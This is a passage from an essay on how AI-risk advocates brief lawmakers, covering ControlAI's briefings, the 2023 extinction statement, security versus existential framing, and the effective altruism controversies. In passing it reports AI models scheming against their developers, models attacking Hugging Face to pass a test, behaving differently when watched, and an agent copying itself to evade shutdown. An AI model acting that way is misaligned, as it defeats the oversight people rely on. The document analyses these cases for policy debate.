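It is also unclear what lawmakers who sign believe. Someone who thinks the experts are wrong could still accept the opening sentence, because it only reports what the experts said. Supporters endorse the warning about national security, but their reasons may vary. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that superintelligence is an existential risk. But she also complained that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, and she wants more investment in British ones. A lawmaker could sign mainly out of concern about that reliance.

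ControlAI has since taken the same approach to Washington. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 offices, according to lgonza, who gives a rate of support only for Britain. That rate is a poor guide to the support ControlAI can expect in Congress, because a backbench member of the House of Lords risks little by signing a statement, while an American representative faces voters every two years and the industry may spend money against them.

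### The 2023 extinction statement as a credential

Akash and García Martínez both relied on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk, published in May 2023. Akash helped draft it and remembers doubting that an open letter would achieve much. Once it was out, he mentioned it at the start of his meetings.

García Martínez explains that if she tells a lawmaker AI could cause human extinction, the lawmaker asks how, and she has to defend the claim without being an authority on the subject. If she says that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction, and hands over the list of signatories, the lawmaker starts to wonder why they signed. The list includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Bill Gates, whose name one reader noticed.

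When a ControlAI employee points to the company chiefs' signatures, she replaces her own ratio in the odds model with theirs. A lawmaker would expect her to warn about AI whatever the facts, but would not expect it of the people building the technology. The signatures are informative because they are unexpected, and some lawmakers were visibly surprised by the names.

This is also why the accusation of regulatory capture does so much harm to this credential. A lawmaker who thinks Altman gains from alarm has no reason to be surprised by his warnings. García Martínez answers by pointing to people whose interests run the other way. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and some company employees gave up valuable shares to criticise their employers. This is a good answer because these people made real sacrifices to give their warnings, while signing a one-sentence statement takes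 very little. More company staff have spoken out in 2026.

The statement has other weaknesses as evidence. The signatories talk to one another and read the same research, so hundreds of signatures count for much less than hundreds of independent judgements. It also gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 50%. This vagueness helped it attract signatures but leaves an official with little to plan around. The statement is also more than three years old, and a lawmaker could reasonably ask whether the signatories have changed their minds.

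García Martínez sometimes cites people closer to the lawmakers instead. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told a security conference in Munich that losing oversight and control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". Quoting a minister shows a cautious lawmaker that it is respectable to voice such concerns, even though a minister is a poor authority on machine learning.

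### How good the evidence is for each signal

The accounts from Washington and Westminster agree on much of what works, but neither Akash nor García Martínez had a comparison group. The experiments had comparison groups but dealt with less alarming topics.

| Signal | Best evidence | What it measured | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's support or introduction | Zelizer's experiment and Fong's study, in Grossmann | Cosponsorship and votes | Moderate, but not on AI |
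| Concrete examples and stories | Schiff and Schiff | Clicks and webinar attendance | Moderate for attention, weak for belief |
| Named authorities | García Martínez; Avey and Desch on Scowcroft's signature | Reactions in meetings; replies to a survey | Weak |
| A clear request | Akash and hath; García Martínez | What staff and lawmakers asked for | Weak |
| Preparation and candour | Akash and hath; García Martínez | The speakers' own impressions | Weak |

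The evidence is strongest for introductions by colleagues, because Zelizer and Fong found by different methods that colleagues influence one another, and García Martínez describes the same effect with AI. But the new supporters may be copying one another, in which case each extra name adds less evidence that the danger is real. The Epoch Times reported that ControlAI's supporters included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, by late 2025. His support should persuade security officials more than that of a member with no defence background, although nobody appears to have tested this.

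Demonstrations seem to help people who have found AI unimpressive. One parliamentary staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. García Martínez often refers to a newspaper article about an experiment by Apollo Research, in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions. She also jokes that a robot doing a backflip gets the point across better than any polished pitch. It may, but a backflip is only evidence of what robots can do, so the feeling it creates could mislead officials about whether people will lose control of them.

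ControlAI could fairly easily test whether naming authorities helps persuade lawmakers. It could randomly choose which lawmakers see the list of signatories at the start of a briefing and which see it at the end, then compare how many in each group have agreed to help halfway through. Until someone does this, García Martínez's account is a plausible report from an experienced advocate, but she uses the list in her pitch and so seldom sees what happens without it.

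A clear request probably does more to get officials to act than to convince them. One member of Parliament interrupted García Martínez to say, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and added that being very aware of a problem was no use on its own. The congressional staff who asked Akash for draft legislation wanted much the same thing. The two accounts are independent and come from different countries, so together they are slightly stronger evidence than either alone. But a lawmaker who asks for a draft bill may already be partly persuaded.

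Both speakers also stress preparation. Akash recommends short papers and business cards, and García Martínez recommends a suit. She puts more emphasis on competence, by which she means knowing the details, saying how certain she is, and admitting when a question falls outside her expertise. Lawmakers meet confident people trying to influence them all day, so sounding confident gives them little reason to trust someone. An advocate who says that one popular fear about AI is probably exaggerated gives a lawmaker some reason to think that her other warnings depend on the facts.

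## What makes an argument about AI risk sound fringe?

An argument sounds fringe when officials decide, before looking at the evidence, that it is not worth examining. One sentence can put them off, even when the advocate is well-presented and has good introductions. Officials seldom explain such decisions, but several have described in public what puts them off. These remarks are weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody has compared how the same officials react to different wordings.

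### Echoes of science fiction

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a graduate degree in AI and wrote software for 30 years, so his scepticism is hard to attribute to ignorance. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, Obernolte (2023) traced AI's supposed dangers to films, sensational news and people's worst imaginings, including "evil robots with red laser eyes". While leading a House task force on AI, he worried less about such robots than about people using AI to piece together personal data and then influence behaviour, according to the Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In later remarks reported by Broadband Breakfast, he called the use of AI to spread disinformation and undermine democracy "probably just as consequential as an army of evil robots".

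Film robots make loss of control easy to dismiss because they want to hurt people. Most researchers who worry about loss of control are not predicting malicious AI. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they meant the company harm. In the speech where he distanced himself from Hollywood scenarios, McCallum said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could still do harm (CNN, 2025).

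An opinion piece on Fox News argued, sensibly, that policymakers should not use fictional scenarios as reasons to regulate AI. But the fact that a danger appears in films is no reason to rule it out either. RAND assessed the risks of asteroid strikes and pandemics for the US government, even though there are films about both.

### "God-like" AI

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, spoke at a forum on AI that Senate leaders held in December 2023. The forum's title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Omaar (2023) objected to Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI", comparing it to the old charge that genetic engineers were "playing God". She argued that such language evokes a story about arrogant scientists bringing on the apocalypse but conveys little about the facts. She also thought it polarised people and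 hindered good-faith work on the risks.

Omaar gave no example of an official who had been put off by the phrase "God-like". It did not stop Sunak from putting Hogarth in charge of Britain's AI taskforce, and the senators had used the word "doomsday" themselves. A better reason to avoid "God-like" is that it does not describe what the system could do. It also implies that precautions would be useless because no government could control the system.

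### A probability without an event

People who work on AI safety often ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* calls this a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. Within an AI lab, a 10% estimate may be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

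When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his figure of more than 10% in September 2026, many people thought it was either a blunder or a way to advertise Anthropic's products before its share offering. Reporters asked Trump that week whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*).

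Whether or not anyone can estimate such a probability reliably, people often attach the same number to different events. Axios gives Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction, while Zhong Yan's commentary on the *Qiushi* website gives it as the chance that people lose control of AI completely. An official might accept one claim and reject the other, and the practitioners in IST's survey rated loss of control as much more likely than extinction.

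### No mechanism and no enemy

In the Fox News interview *Foreign adversaries are going to develop AI for a competitive advantage*, Obernolte asked of an open letter on AI, "What are we trying to prevent?" He said the letter did not make this clear.

Lawfare, which covers national security law, published a more detailed version of the objection in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The reviewer called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. A reader who raises these questions is no longer treating the argument as fringe, because people can investigate them.

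Trump told a reporter why he thought AI would be fine. "We'll always have something to stop them," he said. "We'll have a little gear. Boom." (Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*, 2026). A warning that mentions only extinction does not address this claim. A better one would explain how an AI system might copy itself to other computers before anyone could shut it down, though that might not have persuaded Trump either.

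Security officials are also used to threats from people who intend harm. An intelligence agency can trace a terrorist's money and arrest the terrorist. Loss of control of an AI system may involve only a company that meant no harm, in which case much of the agency's usual work would have no target.

### A false alarm as the precedent

Omaar's example of an earlier scare was the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, which some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists published papers on black holes in colliders, and CERN still addresses the fear on its website. Omaar thought halting the research would have been wrong, but she added that the lack of a catastrophe did not justify ignoring risks.

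An advocate may find this precedent harder to deal with than having none, because it reminds officials of a case where the worriers were wrong. But the comparison is weak. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's beams had been hitting the Earth for billions of years. There has been no comparable natural test of advanced AI. The people who built the collider were also confident that it was safe, while some of the people building AI say that it could kill everyone.

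### Nothing for an agency to do

Akash found that congressional staff wanted to see draft legislation. Omaar did bring senators a proposal for an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The institute's staff would agree on a definition of AGI, write tests for it, and decide in advance whom to notify if someone built it. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it.

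Copying the search for aliens is a slightly odd proposal from someone who complains about grandiose language. But Omaar's institute is specific enough that a civil servant could estimate its cost and write its job descriptions, which nobody could do for a general plea to take extinction seriously.

Officials may also reject a proposal they understand. By late September 2026, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman had all backed slowing the development of advanced AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital officer, replied that there are risks with any technology but that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*). He treated the slowdown as bad policy rather than as a fringe idea. His objection applies only if the United States slows down alone, whereas Senator Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause.

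### Boundary-work and the "doomer"

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' efforts to persuade the public that some people are doing science and others are not (*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, 1983). Scientists pick out features of science that make a rival look unscientific, which protects their own authority, jobs and funding. They may choose different features for different rivals. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, stressed observable facts when contrasting science with religion, but theory when contrasting it with engineering.

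One of Gieryn's cases is phrenology, the practice of judging character from bumps on the skull. Its leading advocate in Edinburgh, George Combe, claimed to be a scientist, and the city's anatomists said he was not. They had good reasons: when the philosopher William Hamilton reported experiments that contradicted one of Combe's claims about the brain, for example, Combe replied that phrenology was only an "estimative" science. But the anatomists also had reputations and university posts to protect. Combe failed to get a professorship, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe to the scientific community.

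The label "doomer", a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, can also make an argument sound fringe. It describes a temperament, so a critic who uses it does not have to say which step of the argument is wrong. On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned a defence industry conference about a "doom loop". According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), he grouped the destruction of humanity with job losses, "fear of data centers" and "fear of change". Grouping them this way treats a claim about AI as another symptom of public anxiety.

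Michael leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster, so he has an interest in where the boundary lies. But Gieryn warns against reducing boundary-work to self-interest, and Michael did give an answer of sorts, saying that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms.

Officials have treated the AI safety movement a little as psychologists treated the phrenologist George Combe. Biden's 2023 executive order and the 2026 threat assessment both mention loss of control, but neither mentions extinction. The parallel is limited, because Hamilton challenged Combe to produce a single practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology, and people who worry about extinction can name several of the world's best-known AI researchers who share their concern. Still, being excluded is not evidence of being right. Combe compared himself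 to Galileo, but he was wrong that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character.

### Restating the danger in security terms

The usual way to avoid sounding fringe is to describe the danger in words that security officials already use. CNAS recommends this in its 2024 primer, which also distances catastrophic risks from "cantankerous, future-oriented debates" about existential ones. It argues that catastrophic risks are overlooked amid those debates and arguments about bias, and it wants officials, companies and journalists to stop using "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

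This wording avoids most of the problems above. CNAS can point to past incidents in finance, cybersecurity and nuclear command as hints of what AI might do. It can also give agencies work, such as having the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security study what happens when people add AI to dangerous systems. AI enthusiasts have a reason to listen too, because a serious accident could turn the public against AI and hold back American development.

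A warning framed in terms of security can still include loss of control, which CNAS lists among the technical problems that could contribute to a catastrophe. But CNAS also tells practitioners not to "over-fixate on worst-case scenarios", and a busy official may take that as permission to consider bioweapons but not loss of control. The licensing framework that four senators proposed the same year covered bioweapons and left out loss of control.

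### The case for saying it outright

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks people who soften their warnings do harm. He argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed, so if a speaker treats the possibility of extinction as embarrassing, officials will too.

Soares describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that the bigger worry was recursive self-improvement leading to a superintelligence that wiped everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

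Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, adds that people notice when a speaker isn't giving their real argument, and then trust the speaker less. He also points out that measures against AI-assisted terrorists would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead officials gradually from terrorism to superintelligence.

His best evidence about security professionals comes from the advance readers of his book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven of these professionals to read it. Five praised it strongly, including Fiona Hill, a former senior director on the National Security Council, and one said they had no time to read it. The other was Jack Shanahan, the retired general who later co-wrote the foreword to IST's survey. Shanahan was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction but said his doubt might be "a failure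 of imagination on my part".

That is a remarkable response to a book with such a title, but it comes from a small group that the writers chose. None of the six who commented held a government post at the time. Most elected officials declined to comment. When Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it publicly, so bluntness may work better in private than in public.

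Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to write openly about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of them concluded that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because politicians such as Vance talked about AI regulation as a way for big companies to keep out competitors, as if extinction had nothing to do with it. He thinks that warning of everyone's death while asking for a yearly report looked suspicious. He concedes that the evidence fits both views, and a bill about extinction might have been even easier to attack.

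His argument is strong against people who use security language to hide their main concern, but it does not apply to an analyst who honestly thinks a biological attack deserves attention first. An advocate can also raise both concerns, as ControlAI does in a statement that mentions extinction and national security. Many British lawmakers have signed it, which is better evidence for candour than the dinner.

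### An objection from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, think the problem is more fundamental than wording. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, starts from the methods that engineers developed for nuclear power during the Cold War. Under these methods, society decides how much risk it will accept from a technology, ideally through its elected representatives. Engineers then have to show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays within that limit.

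Some safety equipment has exact limits on how often it may fail. At the lowest of four standard levels, a safety function may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, at most 0.01%. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast these limits with AI developers' assurances that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", which don't specify a failure rate or a setting.

They argue that speculation about extinction, together with talk of an arms race with China, has let AI developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so unreliable systems reach the armed forces sooner. They also think the AI safety field has made the word "safety" sound speculative. Vance could dismiss it as hand-wringing in the same speech in which he called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering.

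The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy supports Khlaaf and Myers West's point about the arms race, since Hegseth cited the race when he listed testing and certification among possible "blockers". Their point about extinction is weaker, because Hegseth did not use extinction as a reason to hurry, and many of the people who fear it most want AI development to slow down or stop. Their case is stronger against AI companies that warn about superintelligence and also argue, as the Los Angeles Times reports, that regulation would hamper them in competing with China.

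Established thresholds are also hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single use. OpenAI's models caused the damage during a test, before anyone had approved them for any use. A safety engineer could fairly answer that the test was a use and needed its own hazard analysis. It is less clear what failure rate that analysis should assign to a model that behaves differently when a situation looks like a test.

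Officials can raise concerns in safety engineering terms without sounding fringe. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are "not recommended for operational use cases".

### One claim in two wordings

The table takes one worry, that people will lose control of an AI system, and puts it in the two kinds of language.

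| | Existential wording | Security wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Companies may build AI that nobody can control, and it could kill everyone. | An AI agent on an important network may get round its restrictions, copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. |
| Nearest precedent | None | The Hugging Face breach, in part |
| Who would act | The president, Congress and foreign governments | Cyber defence agencies and network owners |
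| Request | Do not build it until someone can show how to control it. | Limit what agents can reach, monitor them and rehearse shutting them down. |

With the security wording, an official can start work this month without settling any argument about superintelligence, and can check whether a rehearsal works.

But describing the risk in security terms leaves out most of its scale. A runaway agent on a network sounds like a bad cyberattack, so an official will spend what a bad cyberattack deserves. The security wording also makes the problem look easier to solve than it may be. A shutdown drill that works on today's agents could fail against a system that understands the drill better than the people running it, yet success with today's agents might persuade officials that they had solved the problem.

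An advocate could keep most of both by starting with the breach, then saying that nobody knows how to guarantee control of much more capable systems and that some leading researchers think losing control of them could kill everyone. The advocate could then ask for the network limits now and for a decision about what evidence would justify stopping development. This takes longer to say, and nobody has tested whether it works better.

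### The boundary moves

Gieryn's *Cultural Boundaries of Science* examines disputes from phrenology to cold fusion and finds no fixed criteria that always separate science from non-science. Which worries about AI are considered respectable has also changed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, warned in a resignation post that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. By 10 September 2026 the post had more than 150 million views, and Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. An unnamed industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried in the administration about an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, but that most of the administration wanted to speed AI up.

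Obernolte also changed his position, at least on what he was willing to legislate. On 23 July 2026, he and five other representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to his office. The full title, "Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting", describes work that a government office could do and doesn't mention robots.

It was now normal to ask a president about extinction from AI, but that did not mean officials believed in the risk. Trump and Michael both dismissed it in the same week that it filled the news. Later that month Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy". People rarely denounce an idea that nobody takes seriously, so this too suggests that the worry had gone from obscure to contested.

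### What "Super Intelligence" concedes

Trump's order of 29 September made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's term for AI, but his reasons suggest this was not a victory for the people who had spent years warning about superintelligence. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," he said that morning. "It's very powerful." A week earlier he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

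Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text of the order, which praises "limitless opportunities" and mentions no danger. The newspaper describes the new name, "Super Intelligence", as an attempt to improve AI's image when 71% of Americans in one poll wanted stricter guardrails.

The worry about superintelligence assumes both that AI will become far more capable than people and that people may be unable to control it. Trump's order partly supports the first assumption by describing today's systems as far beyond what the field's founders imagined, but it doesn't address the second. Without the second, someone can accept that AI is extraordinarily powerful and conclude only that America should have more of it.

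Gieryn describes a similar flexibility in a 1982 report on science and national security. The report separated basic research from technology to keep government controls away from universities, then joined the two again to seek funding. American officials can likewise call AI a new era of intelligence when they are promoting it, and another technology with ordinary risks when someone asks them to slow down.

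Trump did discuss AI risks with technology executives on the day he signed the order, and six of them signed a voluntary accord. The accord calls for risk assessments and outside reviews, with cyberattacks among its main concerns, according to El Cronista. It is better evidence of the administration's worries than the new name, and it suggests that they are mainly about misuse. Trump still ruled out federal regulation.

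The new name could make some conversations easier, because an official can now say "superintelligence" in a meeting without seeming to talk about science fiction. It could also make warnings about losing control of such systems harder to express, because the order defines "Super Intelligence" so broadly that the term could refer to a spam filter. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new definition that reflects the capabilities of the most advanced systems. A narrow definition would give officials a word for the systems that people such as Soares fear, even if the officials don't share that fear.

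## Does association with a fringe group damage the argument?

Advocates can choose their words, but they have much less control over who agrees with them and what officials have heard about those people. In AI safety, the association raised most often is with effective altruism (EA), the movement that has supplied much of the field's money and staff.

EA began as a way to make charity more cost-effective. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces it to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer, who held that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. Some members later concluded that preventing human extinction should come first, because extinction would also deprive all future generations of life, and they turned their attention to AI.

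The effective altruism movement's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and one of its best-known donors, went to prison for fraud. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave another reason in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), saying that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes".

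### Three effects that look alike

Guilt by association happens when officials think less of an argument because of who else believes it or who paid for it. The cleanest test would be to send officials the same memo, name an EA funder on a random half of the copies, and compare the responses. Without such a test, the best evidence would be a case where an official who had no view on a policy turned against it after learning who was behind it.

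The radical flank effect is the effect a movement's extreme wing has on its moderates, including those who have nothing to do with that wing. Extremists may make the moderates look sensible by comparison or make the whole cause look unreasonable. Evidence of the effect would be a change in how officials treat a moderate group when the extreme group becomes more prominent but the moderates' proposals stay the same.

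Sometimes the association changes nobody's mind. Opponents of a policy bring up that some of its supporters belong to an unpopular movement in order to win the argument. They usually objected to the policy already, and they tend to overlook the same association when that suits them.

### EA-funded staff in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely aligned with EA, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation funded them through a small non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a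 Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who came straight from OpenAI.

The arrangement was legal, but two ethics specialists objected to it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Both objections would apply equally to fellows from an oil company, so neither depends on EA being strange.

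Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the organisation did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said candidates did not need any particular worldview.

None of the offices that answered Politico said it would let its fellow go. Heinrich's spokesperson said his office benefited from fellows, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions. Two years later Blumenthal co-sponsored the bill that named loss of control as a danger, so the publicity evidently did not put him off the subject. But his office's first replies to a reporter are weak evidence of what staff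 thought privately.

The shared funding is a fair reason to discount some warnings. Open Philanthropy had also given money to RAND, CNAS, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement. A senator might hear much the same warning from a fellow, two of these think tanks and the statement, and count them as four independent sources despite the shared funding.

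Suppose the senator initially puts the chance that the danger is real at 5%, and any one of these warnings would double the odds. Four independent warnings would raise the estimate to 46%. If all four repeated one judgement, the estimate should rise only to about 9.5%. The right estimate is somewhere in between, because these organisations employ many people who do their own research.

RAND, for example, does not seem to be controlled by its donor. Marek Posard, a military sociologist there, told VentureBeat that neither EA nor the opposing pro-acceleration movement was "particularly helpful". RAND also declined to give any probability for an AI catastrophe in its 2024 assessment of catastrophic risks, which would be strange if it were being paid to spread alarm.

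### RAND and the standards agency

RAND's funding came up again two months later. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They had learned that NIST planned to give research grants to two outside groups without apparent competition. They also complained that AI safety researchers often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

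The letter did not name the groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as RAND, citing two anonymous people. They also said the lawmakers and their staff were concerned about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing focus on existential risk. One of the two people worked on AI policy at a major technology company, which may have had its own interest in who advised the government.

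In their letter, the lawmakers mainly complained about procedure and quality. They cited, as a worrying example, a RAND report on AI and biosecurity that had not gone through academic peer review. A committee that cares about measurement could have made the same complaint about a think tank with no link to EA. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not decided anything. The letter therefore made it harder to award a grant without competition, but it is weak evidence that the EA connection was the reason.

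Senator Ted Cruz made the connection openly in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz demanded to know RAND's part in writing Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He pointed out that Matheny was one of five trustees with a role in overseeing Anthropic and that RAND had taken about $16 million from Open Philanthropy. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, which was wrong, although Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

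Cruz mostly objected to the order for other reasons. He described AI regulation as a new opportunity to spy on Americans and restrict their speech, and spent much of the letter on RAND's earlier research into misinformation. He mentioned EA by name only once, to describe someone who had just left OpenAI's board. Someone with those views would have opposed the order even if RAND had no connection to EA, so the association looks more like an argument he used against the order than the reason he opposed it.

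Cruz's letter is also good evidence that officials had listened to people with EA ties. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico calls a well-known effective altruist, had made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. In the letter, Cruz complained that Biden's order adopted all six.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, seemed likely to be a harder case because critics targeted him personally. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign if he got a senior job at the AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future should take priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

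If the report was right, this is the clearest example of guilt by association in a government agency. NIST's scientists were not known opponents of AI regulation, and the reported objection was to Christiano's beliefs and connections. But the report relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not give the number of people who had threatened to leave. The staff who objected also thought that managers had rushed the hiring, which would annoy employees whoever the candidate was.

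Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the work on weapons that Biden's order required. But he also sympathised with the scientists, because NIST was used to careful measurement and the new institute would have to evaluate risks that were still hypothetical.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo still named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He stayed until 2026, more than a year into an administration whose officials were openly hostile to EA. His association with EA may have made his arrival unpleasant, but the officials who appointed him gave more weight to his expertise.

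### What lawmakers held against the movement

Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a feature from late 2023, collected harsh descriptions of effective altruists in Washington. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called effective altruism a "cult". An anonymous researcher spoke of "an epic infiltration". Others mentioned group houses and polyamory, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

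Those remarks came from researchers and policy specialists, while the elected officials in the same article had different complaints. Representative Ted Lieu thought the people warning about existential threats were sincere, but he wondered why so few of them also asked him to regulate facial recognition. Representative Valerie Foushee called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Senator Cory Booker came closest to judging the messengers, observing that the technology industry does not select for the diversity of America. He said he was also concerned about existential risks, but that AI was already affecting people, for example in the selection of job applicants.

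Lieu and Booker were in effect saying that the movement's priorities were too narrow. An advocate can answer this by also supporting action on present harms, without cutting ties with anyone. It is much harder to answer someone who thinks the advocate belongs to a cult, because a cult member would also sincerely deny it.

Senator Mitt Romney, by contrast, was persuaded. After hearing Alstott and other witnesses in September 2023, he said their testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". He may not have known about Alstott's ties to EA then, but by the following April, when he and three colleagues published their licensing framework, newspapers had been reporting on EA's influence in Washington for months. The framework omits loss of control, a risk particularly associated with EA. This may reflect the government's lack of experts on the subject, which is a simpler explanation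 than embarrassment about the movement.

Alstott had also circulated a licensing proposal. In an April 2023 email, he told a group of recipients that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was unfinished. That is an ordinary reason, but when a reporter later obtained the email, the request for secrecy fitted the story of a hidden network. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, complained that Open Philanthropy's whole operation was "all kind of hidden."

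### The movement's extreme wing

EA has both moderates and radicals. In Politico's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a leading influence on the movement, argued that stopping dangerous AI would be worth a war between nuclear-armed states. Most effective altruists would not go that far. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called Yudkowsky's position "kind of a ridiculous idea".

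Positions like Yudkowsky's may have hurt moderates. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of engineered systems at Delft University of Technology, no longer wanted to call his work "AI safety" because it was "a tainted word now". He works in the Netherlands, though, and was not reporting how any American official had treated him. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, repeated a rumour that effective altruists were having trouble getting through to officials because they asked for huge changes instead of modest, concrete ones.

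A fringe group could also help a moderate argument, because compulsory safety testing looks like a compromise beside a demand to stop AI development altogether. Representative Greg Casar's case resembles this. thezvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book convinced Casar of the existential risk. After the Hugging Face breach, Casar called for mandatory independent testing, a much smaller step than the book recommends. But this is direct persuasion by the extreme wing rather than a radical flank effect, which would need an official who rejected the book and warmed to a moderate group as a result.

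Social psychologists have tested how members of the public react to a movement's radical flank, mostly using climate and animal rights protests. People tend to like a group less when it uses extreme tactics, but those tactics can make a moderate group in the same movement look more reasonable. These findings do not show how officials would react. Participants usually read a short description of two unfamiliar groups. A Senate staff member may have met both the radical and the moderate group, knows which has a workable bill, and has to consider who will be angry if the senator supports it.

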